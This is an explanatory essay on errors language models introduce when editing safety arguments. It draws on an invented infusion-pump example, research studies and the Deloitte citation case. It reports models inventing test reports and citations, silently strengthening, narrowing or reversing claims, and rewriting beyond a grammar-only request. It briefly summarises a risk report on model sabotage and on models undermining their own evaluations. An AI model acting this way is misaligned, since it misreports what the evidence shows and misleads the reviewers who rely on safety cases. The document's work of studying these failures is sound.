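# Errors that language models introduce when they edit safety arguments, and how to prevent them

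## What a safety argument is and what an edit can damage

A safety argument gives the reasons for believing that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting, and cites the evidence for them. A safety case is the full document containing the argument and its evidence. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers other properties, such as security. Engineers write safety cases for aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and driverless cars, and AI developers have started to write similar documents about their own models.

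These documents are long and need frequent revision, so someone might use a large language model to revise them. The model will fix the grammar and cut the padding, but it may also add a claim that nobody has established, make a cautious claim bolder, or delete the reference that links a claim to its test report. The edited version can read better than the original even with these errors.

### Who writes safety cases, and how big they get

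Safety cases came out of industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where developers used to assure safety by following specific design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move from these rules to safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that the rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems comprehensively. Readers of a safety case should presume the system unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise. The developer writes the document, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to build, deploy, buy or license the system.

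Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. They also report the complaint that safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write and review. That difficulty would make a subtle error introduced by an edit harder to catch.

Part of the difficulty is size. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), citing earlier work by Maksimov and colleagues, reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 supporting documents. Writing and maintaining a large case by hand can take several months. A case also draws on requirements, designs and safety analyses that are kept elsewhere. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering with assurance cases, points out that when one of these changes, somebody has to work out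 how the change affects the argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is structured much like a safety argument. One part concerns sabotage, meaning that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In that part, Anthropic bases its assessment of the model's goals and capabilities on four numbered claims. They cover what to expect given experience with earlier models, what the company's tests of the model's goals found, whether the model could have undermined those tests, and how much it can do or reason without being observed. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months, which would mean frequent redrafting.

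### Claims, evidence and the diagram that links them

A claim is a statement that the author has to show to be true. Evidence is whatever the author cites to support a claim, such as a test result, an analysis or a record. Several layers of smaller claims usually connect the top claim ("the pump is acceptably safe") to the evidence, and when the argument is written in plain prose, a reader can easily lose track of what supports what.

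Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, shows the layers as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which uses a fictional factory press as an example. A rectangle at the top holds the main claim, that the press is acceptably safe to operate at one named plant. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy, which explains how the smaller claims together support the larger one. Here the strategy is to address each identified hazard in turn. One hazard is that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands. A rectangle claims that the design sufficiently mitigates this hazard, and another supports that claim by stating that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts. A finished branch ends in a circle, called a solution, which only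 refers to a piece of evidence and makes no claim of its own.

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by". Arrows with hollow heads attach the circumstances in which a claim holds. Context, in a box with rounded ends, defines terms or limits the scope of a claim. An assumption, in an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unproven. A justification, in an oval marked J, gives the author's reason for a choice. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, so authors need not repeat them, but a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

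A solid arrow from a claim to a piece of evidence means that the evidence is sufficient to establish the claim. SCSC adds that drawing the arrow does not make the evidence sufficient, so readers have to judge that for themselves.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission, which would be in doubt if the battery monitor were inaccurate or uncalibrated. SCSC's standard distinguishes two ways to attack an argument. Rebuttal gives evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, an old incident report of a failure rebuts the claim that the failure has never occurred. Undercutting accepts the facts but attacks the inference. For example, the inference that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is travelling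 at 80 mph is undercut if the road is private. In GSN diagrams, a challenge is a dashed arrow, and whatever it defeats is crossed out.

Defeaters keep emerging after the first version of a safety case is finished. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also appear during regulatory audits and ongoing maintenance, as assumptions fail or the setting changes. Many qualifications in a mature safety case exist because someone raised a doubt and the author narrowed the claim to meet it. Such a qualification looks like clutter to an editor who doesn't know about the doubt.

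### An invented example

Here is an invented passage from the safety case of a hospital infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a patient's vein. Air in the line can harm the patient, so the pump has a detector that should stop it when air comes through, and a filter on the line that also catches air.

> In bench tests of firmware 2.3, the air-in-line detector stopped the pump in 1,196 of 1,200 trials (report TR-14). This supports the claim that the detector limits air infusion in adult use, provided the line filter is fitted.

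Nearly every phrase has a job.

| Words | Job | Place in a GSN diagram |
|---|---|---|
| "firmware 2.3" | Version: which software the engineers tested | Context |
| "1,196 of 1,200" | Count: what happened, and over how many trials | Lowest claim, which the report backs directly |
| "report TR-14" | Source: where a reader can check the count | Solution |
| "supports" | Strength of support: how far the tests establish the claim | Solid-headed arrow |
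| "in adult use" | Scope: the patients to whom the claim applies | Context |
| "provided the line filter is fitted" | Condition: what has to be true for the claim to hold | Assumption |

The condition concerns a separate piece of equipment, which is normal in a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* advises authors to document how one system depends on another, for example by arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration.

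An editor who changes "1,196 of 1,200" to "99.7%" keeps the statement true but removes the sample size, which a reviewer needs to judge how strong the evidence is. The detector missed four times in 1,200 trials. If the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.1% to 0.85%. Success in 299 of 300 trials also rounds to 99.7%, but the interval then reaches about 1.8%, roughly twice as high.

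"Supports" is weaker than the solid arrow that would represent it in GSN. "Limits" is also modest, and the author could not accurately have written that the detector keeps all air out, because it has four recorded misses.

### The editing jobs

Research on language models and assurance cases has mostly concerned tasks other than editing. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) found proposals for generating arguments, generating defeaters and formalising parts of arguments. A writer who wants a safety argument edited might ask a model to correct the grammar, shorten a chapter, or harmonise chapters by six engineers so that they use the same terms and style. The writer might also ask the model to update the text to match a new version of the system, or to "strengthen" it, which means making it more convincing when the writer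 has supplied no new evidence.

Clearer prose would help the people who review safety arguments. SCSC's standard describes reviewers doing "industrial archaeology" to dig an argument out of a badly presented document, and going through repeated rounds of comments on presentation before anyone reaches the content.

How the model makes the change also matters. In a whole-text rewrite, it writes out the entire passage again, including sentences that needed no change. In a patch edit, it specifies only the words to replace, and ordinary software copies the rest. Either becomes an unchecked edit if someone accepts it without comparing the new text with both the old text and the evidence. People are more likely to do this when the output is fluent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without looking for signs that it is wrong.

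### Three kinds of damage

A false fact is a statement in the edited text that is untrue or that no source supports, such as an added statement that the 1,200 trials covered three flow rates when TR-14 records only one. A change of meaning makes a claim stronger, weaker or different, as when "limits air infusion" becomes "prevents air infusion". Broken support occurs when an edit removes or weakens the link between a claim and its evidence. For example, an editor might extend the claim to pumps running firmware 2.4 when the only test report covers firmware 2.3.

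When a language model introduces a false fact, researchers usually call it a hallucination, a term that also covers statements the model's sources do not support. The firmware case is a known problem even without language models. SCSC's standard includes almost the same example as a problem of relevance, in which a claim about a later version of some software rests on tests of an earlier one.

These categories overlap. If the editor changes "2.3" to "2.4" in the sentence that describes the tests, the edit introduces a false fact and also damages the support for the claim. The categories are still worth separating because a checker has to look in a different place for each. They can catch an invented flow rate by reading the test report, and the change to "prevents" by reading the original sentence. To find broken support, they have to trace the claim to its evidence and decide whether the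 evidence still supports it.

Logical entailment is a useful test of whether an edit changes meaning. One text entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Prevents air infusion" entails "limits air infusion", but the reverse is not true, so changing "limits" to "prevents" adds a claim nobody has shown. Changing "limits" to "may limit" adds no new claim, but it can still do harm because a higher-level claim may depend on the stronger wording. A safe rewording must both entail the original and be entailed by it.

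### Why one word can matter so much

Terms in a safety case work as labels, and people using other sections of the 500-page document rely on them. If an editor changes "detector" to "sensor" to avoid repetition, as a writer might in an essay, the sentence may now refer to a different part with its own test report.

Inheritance makes this worse, because context applies to everything beneath it. Deleting "adult" from one box near the top extends every claim below it to children, even though the wording of those claims hasn't changed. An edit can also damage the claims above it. Several smaller claims together support a larger one, so if an edit narrows one of them, the larger claim loses part of its support even though nobody edited it.

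An edit can change a safety claim by removing or moving one small word. SCSC's standard warns authors about "all", "any" and "every", and gives "all hazards have been mitigated" as an oversimplification of a case where all the *major* hazards have been. "Major" is the sort of adjective a model would remove when asked to shorten the text. The standard also warns that a misplaced "only" can make a sentence ambiguous. Leaving a word unchanged can also change a requirement when a British document is adapted for American use. If a light flashes "momentarily", a British reader will understand that it flashes briefly, and an American reader that it will flash soon.

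Edits can damage numbers just as easily. In a safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for an AI model, risk is unacceptable if the model's probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 10⁻⁷ or more per year. An edit that changed the exponent to −6 would let the developer run ten times the risk.

Reviewers usually know less about the system than the author does, as SCSC's standard notes, so they may not notice a phrase that is wrong but plausible. Bad reasoning in a safety case can have grave consequences. Gohar and Lutz cite a major aviation accident that followed the failure of a minimum safe altitude warning system. Earlier work attributed the accident to incomplete and flawed reasoning in the safety case. Gohar and Lutz do not suggest that an edit caused the flaw, but an edit can introduce a similar one into a sound argument.

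Anthropic's overall risk ratings show how small an edit can damage a safety argument. Anthropic rates the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", and gives the same rating to the risk that its models help people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A model instructed to make the wording consistent could reasonably change all four ratings to "very low", and readers could then no longer tell which risk Anthropic is least sure about.

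## How edits introduce false facts

A language model can put a false fact into a sentence that nobody asked it to change. A spell-checker changes only the words it corrects, so people who think of a model as a better spell-checker may not look for this error.

### What happens during a whole-text rewrite

Suppose an engineer pastes the pump passage into a chatbot and asks it to fix the grammar. Software splits the instruction and the passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, based on the instruction, the original passage and what it has written so far. Software picks one of the more probable tokens, though not always the most probable, and adds it to the output. This repeats until the new passage is complete.

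When a model edits a document by rewriting it in full, it generates even the unchanged words again. It usually reproduces an identifier such as "TR-14" correctly because, with the original in its input, it gives "14" a very high probability after "TR-". But nothing in the process compares the two versions, so if the model writes "TR-41" instead, the error stays. A patch edit avoids this problem outside the patch, because the model doesn't regenerate that text.

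In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings of two symbols exactly, and to convert lists of synthetic measurements into a format for computer code without changing the values. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, even though the strings were well within their input limits. Accuracy was lower on longer strings, often well below 50%.

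Wen and colleagues' explanation is that a model copies text by finding an earlier place where the preceding tokens look similar and predicting the token that came next there. If the text repeats itself, several places match and the model can continue from the wrong one. To test this, they repeated a short block of symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The models copied the string correctly less often when more of the repetition remained.

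These strings were repetitive by design, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary prose. But safety cases contain a lot of near-repetition. A chapter might describe 40 hazards in the same wording with different numbers. If the matching explanation is right, a model rewriting that chapter could attach one hazard's test result to another. Wen and colleagues did not test such documents.

Even a low error rate adds up in a long document. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reproduces 99.9% of figures, dates and references correctly, and that a 500-page safety case has ten of them per page. A model that rewrote the whole text would get about five of the 5,000 wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of making no errors would be about 0.7%.

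Asking a model to correct only grammar doesn't remove the risk, because the model still rewrites everything. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of human-written essays even when given that instruction.

### Why models guess when a fact is missing

Besides miscopying facts from the original, models add facts that it doesn't contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these additions to both pretraining and post-training.

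In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. They prove that a model which does badly at judging must also do badly at writing:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the model's error rate on a test that is half valid statements and half plausible errors ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for every right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is normally small after pretraining. So err is at least about twice err_iiv.

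The errors are worst for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The contents of a test report are similar, because nobody can work out from general knowledge what TR-14 found, and a manufacturer's internal report is unlikely to be in the training data at all.

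The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 60% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

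They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so a guess by the model that is 60% sure would now score 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, and the model should abstain.

Developers also often train models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can therefore earn more reward for inventing a plausible fact than for admitting that it doesn't know.

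Researchers disagree about how far better training could fix this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input, which would mean that developers can only manage the problem. But it also cites evidence that larger models can estimate reasonably well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true/false questions are right. A model could in principle use such estimates to decide when to leave a gap unfilled. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make an error, though it would be useless.

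Kalai and colleagues analyse question answering rather than editing, but their argument also applies when an edit contains something like an exam question, such as a citation with a missing page number. Giving the model documents to search helps, but they point out that the model is still rewarded for guessing when the search finds nothing.

### Requests that invite invention

Some editing requests require information that the model doesn't have. To "complete the references", it needs details that the draft lacks. To "expand this section", it needs new material that the user hasn't provided. "Strengthen the evidence" is probably the worst of these requests, because strengthening evidence requires another test, which the model can't run.

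Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that models generally do as they are told, and will likely produce weak but plausible arguments if the user's instructions point that way. He adds that Claude Sonnet 4.6, under a standing instruction to be candid, generally declines to make legal arguments that are objectively wrong. An instruction to be candid might not help as much when a user asks a model to "strengthen the evidence" in a safety argument, because that doesn't sound like a request for anything wrong.

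Here is an invented example of what could come back if an engineer made that request about the pump:

> In bench tests of firmware 2.3, the air-in-line detector stopped the pump in 1,196 of 1,200 trials (report TR-14). A follow-up series of 600 trials at three flow rates confirmed this result (report TR-15). Together, the reports support the claim that the detector limits air infusion in adult use, provided the line filter is fitted.

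There is no TR-15, and nobody ran the 600 trials. The edit kept every fact in the original, so a reviewer who checks only for that will find nothing wrong. TR-15 is also the number a reader would expect after TR-14. It would be worse if the company had a TR-15 about something else, such as the battery, because a quick check that the report exists would then succeed.

False facts can take several forms in a safety document:

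| Form | Invented example from the pump's safety case |
|---|---|
| Reference | An article on air detectors that no journal ever published |
| Test report | TR-15 |
| Clause of a standard | "Clause 14.6" of a standard that ends at clause 12 |
| Figure or date | "Tested in March", when the engineers ran the trials in May |
| Finding credited to a real source | TR-14, a bench test, cited as proof that the detector works on hospital wards |

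Models sometimes make these additions inside existing sentences. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve student essays and other short arguments, then compared the versions. Llama 3.1, an older model and the strongest they tested, added fewer than one new sentence for every two texts on average. But it inserted many more appositions, which are phrases that add detail to a noun, as in "the detector, a dual-sensor ultrasonic unit, stopped the pump". In a small sample that they read by hand, it also added references. The models generally shortened the longer texts but lengthened the shortest ones by about 40%, apparently by adding detail. Models asked to rate the results scored the rewritten arguments higher for persuasiveness and coherence.

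### Deloitte's assurance review

In the best-documented case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the IT system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on welfare. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended. Deloitte delivered the 237-page final report in July 2025.

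Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors by reading the report. A passage credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at his university, with a book that he had never heard of and that was outside her field (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He alerted the press, and the Australian Financial Review questioned the department and Deloitte on 22 August.

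In an enquiry released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist listed two books by Crawford that don't exist, one of which the report cited on five pages. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles. The journalist also questioned an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and a real article by Terry Carney that the report cited under the wrong title. Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify design principles for the software, but Carney had argued in it against excessive conditions on welfare.

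A second enquiry, five days later, concerned a court case on welfare debts. According to further files from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the report quoted "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order. The judge's name was Davies, the quotation appeared nowhere in the order, and the order had no paragraph 25 or 26. In three places, Deloitte also gave the case the citation number of an unrelated migration case. As with a reference to TR-15 when TR-15 is about the battery, the number was real but belonged to the wrong document.

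In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said its investigation had concluded that AI tools caused the citation errors. Its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project: shortening an existing summary of the court case, and completing and formatting the draft citations according to a style guide. For the citations, the team had given the tools the complete source list along with the drafts.

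Both of these were editing jobs, and the model was given the source material each time. That makes the case more relevant to safety arguments than one in which somebody asks a chatbot to write a report from scratch. The models were already old in 2025, so the case provides little evidence of how often a current model would make the same mistakes.

People had chances to notice the errors. Three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included several dead links in the footnotes. Some had a stray space in the address. Three led to a "page not found" error, which can mean that a page has moved or never existed. Deloitte wrote in its letter that its team had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

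The department's files include a line-by-line check of the citations, made after the scandal broke. Some of the errors it lists are small and easy to miss. One footnote cites "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles" instead of Miklos A. Vasarhelyi and Michael G. Alles. Another credits a Senate report to the wrong committee. The check doesn't show which errors came from a model, and people make mistakes like these too.

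In September the department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, also disputed a statement in Deloitte's letter and wrote that nobody had told the department that AI tools caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund and issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of AI, but maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. In October the Australian chief executive of Deloitte (2025) apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

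Deloitte may be right that its findings are still valid, if they are based on its analysis of the software. That defence is weaker for a safety argument, because a claim supported only by a nonexistent report has no support.

The following month, Fortune (2025) reported apparently fabricated research in another Deloitte report, which had cost a Canadian government about a million dollars.

In a small example from safety engineering, Graydon and Lehman of NASA show the AI-generated summary that Google returned for a search about safety cases for "PES", which here presumably means programmable electronic systems. The summary expanded the abbreviation as "Personal Protective Equipment". It gave a fairly reasonable outline of what a safety case contains, then discussed masks and gloves.

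If one edit drops the definition of PES, the next could supply a wrong one. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which compares scientific abstracts with rewrites by 23 model versions, two raters independently noticed rewrites that used an abbreviation without defining it.

### How often models add unsupported facts

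The clearest recent figures come from medicine. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), 12 models rewrote patients' accounts of their illnesses in a style close to a clinical case description. The accounts were based on cases from a set of medical exam questions. In the two patient styles that differed most from clinical writing, 34% of the rewrites stated an age the patient had not given, typically about eight years off. Between 19% and 29% contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or drug dose. In a third style the figure was 8%.

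The invented details were typical of clinical descriptions. The models often added stock negatives such as "no known drug allergies". About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam question, which suggests that the models sometimes recalled the textbook case.

These percentages don't apply directly to safety arguments. A patient's story lacks many things that a clinical description needs, whereas a safety argument that only needs tidying should already have most of its parts. The pattern is still worrying, because safety arguments have stock statements too, such as "no further hazards were identified". An editor might barely notice that statement, but it is a safety claim that somebody has to show is true.

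Rewriting the accounts also raised average accuracy on the medical questions by 2.2 points among the 11 models that could follow the rewriting instruction. Someone who looked only at that result would have approved the rewrites despite their invented values.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) classifies the damage models do when they edit documents repeatedly. Deleted content accounted for 70–73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for two stronger models, Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most of the rest of the stronger models' damage was content they had distorted or made up. A second way of classifying the failures found a smaller gap between models, with deletion at 28–43% of the damage for all of them. The stronger models did less damage overall, but a reviewer may well find an altered number harder to spot than a missing paragraph.

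No comparable figure seems to exist for safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, eight of which included a study of the models' performance. Those studies tested models on notation, compared their output with human-written arguments, or compared models and prompts with one another. None of them counted the false facts that a model adds to an existing argument.

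### "Hallucination" or "bullshit"

In 2024, philosophers at the University of Glasgow argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for these errors because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world correctly and sometimes misperceives it. A language model perceives nothing, and it produces "TR-15" by the same process as "TR-14". They preferred "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in a 1986 essay to mean speech or text produced without regard for whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) distinguishes "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about their motives, from "soft" bullshit, in which the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth.

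Graydon and Lehman apply the idea to assurance arguments. They think it makes reviewers suitably sceptical by reminding them that a model can reproduce patterns from its training data where those patterns don't apply. They expect models to struggle with unusual cases, which a safety argument must get right. *Machine Bullshit* reports measurements in which training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference to truth and more statements that are true but misleading.

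Routledge rejects the label "bullshit" in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) and, more plainly, in a magazine article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that a chatbot lacks the ulterior motive of Frankfurt's bullshitter. An actor rehearsing lines is also indifferent to whether they are true, and nobody would call that bullshit. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in the way that matters. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. He prefers separate words for separate faults, such as "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with no basis.

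The compass comparison seems fair for facts that appear many times in the training data. It is much less reassuring for a safety case, where the important facts are often recorded in a single internal report. If the model doesn't have that report, there is no particular reason to expect the most probable number to be correct.

Whether a reviewer calls these errors "hallucination" or "bullshit" makes little practical difference, though each word has a drawback. "Hallucination" suggests an occasional, obvious lapse, but a reader could easily miss that two authors' first names were swapped. It also suggests that a model given the right sources will be accurate, which wasn't true of Deloitte's citations. "Bullshit" could lead a reviewer to reject good corrections along with bad ones. Either way, the reviewer has to check every fact in the new text against its source, including the plausible ones.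 Asking to see TR-15, for example, would reveal that it doesn't exist.

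## How edits change the meaning of true statements

An edit can leave every fact correct and still turn a claim into one that the author never made. Asking to see the test report won't expose the problem, because the report exists and the edited text cites it correctly. Suppose an engineer asks a model to shorten the pump passage and gets this back:

> Bench tests confirm that the air-in-line detector reliably limits air infusion (report TR-14).

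The new version is a third as long and reads better, but it omits the firmware version, the four misses, the restriction to adults and the line filter, and it changes "supports" to "confirms".

### Six ways to change a claim

The last two rows of this table use other invented sentences from the pump's safety case.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger certainty | "This supports the claim that the detector limits air infusion" | "This confirms that the detector limits air infusion" |
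| Wider scope | "limits air infusion in adult use" | "limits air infusion" |
| Lost condition | "limits air infusion, provided the line filter is fitted" | "limits air infusion" |
| Lost count | "stopped the pump in 1,196 of 1,200 trials" | "reliably stopped the pump" |
| Changed obligation | "The nurse shall check the line filter before each infusion" | "The nurse should check the line filter before each infusion" |
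| Reversal | "The gain from a more sensitive detector does not outweigh the extra false alarms" | "The extra false alarms do not outweigh the gain from a more sensitive detector" |

The word "reliably" leaves out the failure rate, which is 4 in 1,200, or 0.33%. A reviewer needs that rate, and an estimate of how often air enters the line, to decide whether the risk is tolerable. Two readers may take "reliably" to mean quite different rates.

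In engineering standards, "shall" normally marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If an edit changes "shall" to "should", a nurse who skips the filter check is only ignoring advice, not breaking a rule. The claim about air infusion assumes that the filter is fitted, so weakening the rule makes that assumption less reliable. A model could easily make this change when asked for plainer English, because "shall" sounds old-fashioned.

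A reviewer can miss a reversal because the two versions in the table share nearly all their words, and both are grammatical and plausible. To catch the error, the reviewer would need to know which version the engineers believed.

### The 100 writers and the 86 essays

The study by Abdulhai and colleagues is one of the most relevant on this subject because it compares models' revisions with people's revisions of the same texts. It also includes an experiment on how people write with a model's help.

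In that experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and the other 45 wrote alone. About half of the 55 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The other 27 used it to generate much of their text. Their essays were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than those of people without a model. These heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. An author's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether the text still expresses the author's view.

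The study only randomized access to the model, though. People decided how heavily to use it, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write. The result also mostly concerns text that a model generated, so it is weak evidence about editing.

In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote an argument for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku with five kinds of instruction: general revision, "minimal" revision, grammar revision, completion and expansion.

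The comparison used text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between two lists roughly measures how much the content changed. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions generally moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded an essay, but they also appeared under the "minimal" and grammar instructions.

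One of the grammar edits reversed a claim. A student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The edited sentence now gives a point in favour of self-driving cars as the reason America is not ready for them.

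In another grammar edit, GPT-5 mini softened a claim and made other changes unrelated to grammar. The student had concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". In the edited version, they are only "likely" to be a hindrance, and only "in the near term". The model also added a recommendation to continue cautious testing and an argument about how current AI copes with weather and sudden obstacles.

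Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, to see whether professionals are more careful. On papers with one human-written review and one that a detector classified as AI-generated, the AI-classified reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human-written ones, and commented less on clarity. This compares texts by different reviewers, so it can't show whether a model changed what any particular reviewer meant.

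### What the "minimal" and grammar results prove

According to the study's appendix, the "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". That asks for a whole-text rewrite, so a large change in response is weak evidence of whether a model would obey a real limit. The grammar prompt, "Revise this essay for grammar", is closer to what an engineer might type, but it doesn't forbid other changes.

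The expert feedback also complicates the grammar result. In the main experiment, the models received this feedback with the draft, and it covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model asked to revise for grammar could therefore receive conflicting instructions, such as a comment about weak evidence. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the feedback out, the shift from grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini, so the feedback may have caused about two thirds of the original shift.

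A repeat of the analysis used a different embedding model, which gives numbers on a different scale. Without feedback, the grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, while the "minimal" rewrites shifted them by 0.347 and 0.240. Asking the models to fix only grammar therefore seems to have made them change the essays much less.

Embedding distance is also a poor substitute for checking the claims. An edit that reverses a claim but keeps almost every word might produce only a small distance, and a thorough change of style might produce a large one even if every claim survived. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed students' conclusions, but they give examples rather than a count of how many of the 86 conclusions changed. All three models were also small and cheap. The study is good evidence that a small model can reverse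 a claim during a grammar edit, but an engineer can't use it to estimate how often this will happen.

### Does "change only the grammar" work?

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested this instruction on stronger models for grammar correction, using thousands of sentences by English learners and students, together with human corrections. It compared a request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors with one that asked for minimal, precise edits and told the model not to rewrite or paraphrase.

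With the stricter wording, the share of edits that matched a human correction rose from 58% to 70% for one of the three strongest models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). But the share of human corrections that the model also made fell from 51% to 31%.

An edit that doesn't match may still be correct, because there are often several ways to correct an error, and it may leave the meaning unchanged. Karpo and Chernodub describe the typical unrequested edits as swapped synonyms, rephrased clauses and stylistic polish. Those are harmless in an essay, but in a safety case even a synonym can refer to the wrong part. Professional engineers presumably make fewer grammatical errors than language learners, so a larger share of the edits to their text could be unnecessary.

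Longer, more specific instructions worked better. With a carefully tuned prompt and several sentences at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 78 out of 100 on a standard test, within 0.4 points of the best specially trained system. This suggests that the short instruction fails partly because it doesn't specify what counts as an error.

Models also change text outside the passage they are asked to edit. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared 200 edits that people had made to scientific abstracts with models' attempts to improve the same passages. The models often changed other sentences too. Narrower requests helped, but the models still revised whole sentences significantly more often than the people had. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) found a similar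 difference in edits meant to make arguments more appropriate for a discussion. People tended to keep related changes together and preserve the meaning, while models scattered their changes and often altered the meaning noticeably.

A model that is good at fixing bugs may still change more code than necessary. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on bugs for which the researchers knew the smallest fix. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the programs at the first attempt, but it made over four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. Code is only an analogy for prose, and an editor can't check a safety argument for unwanted changes by rerunning tests, as a programmer can.

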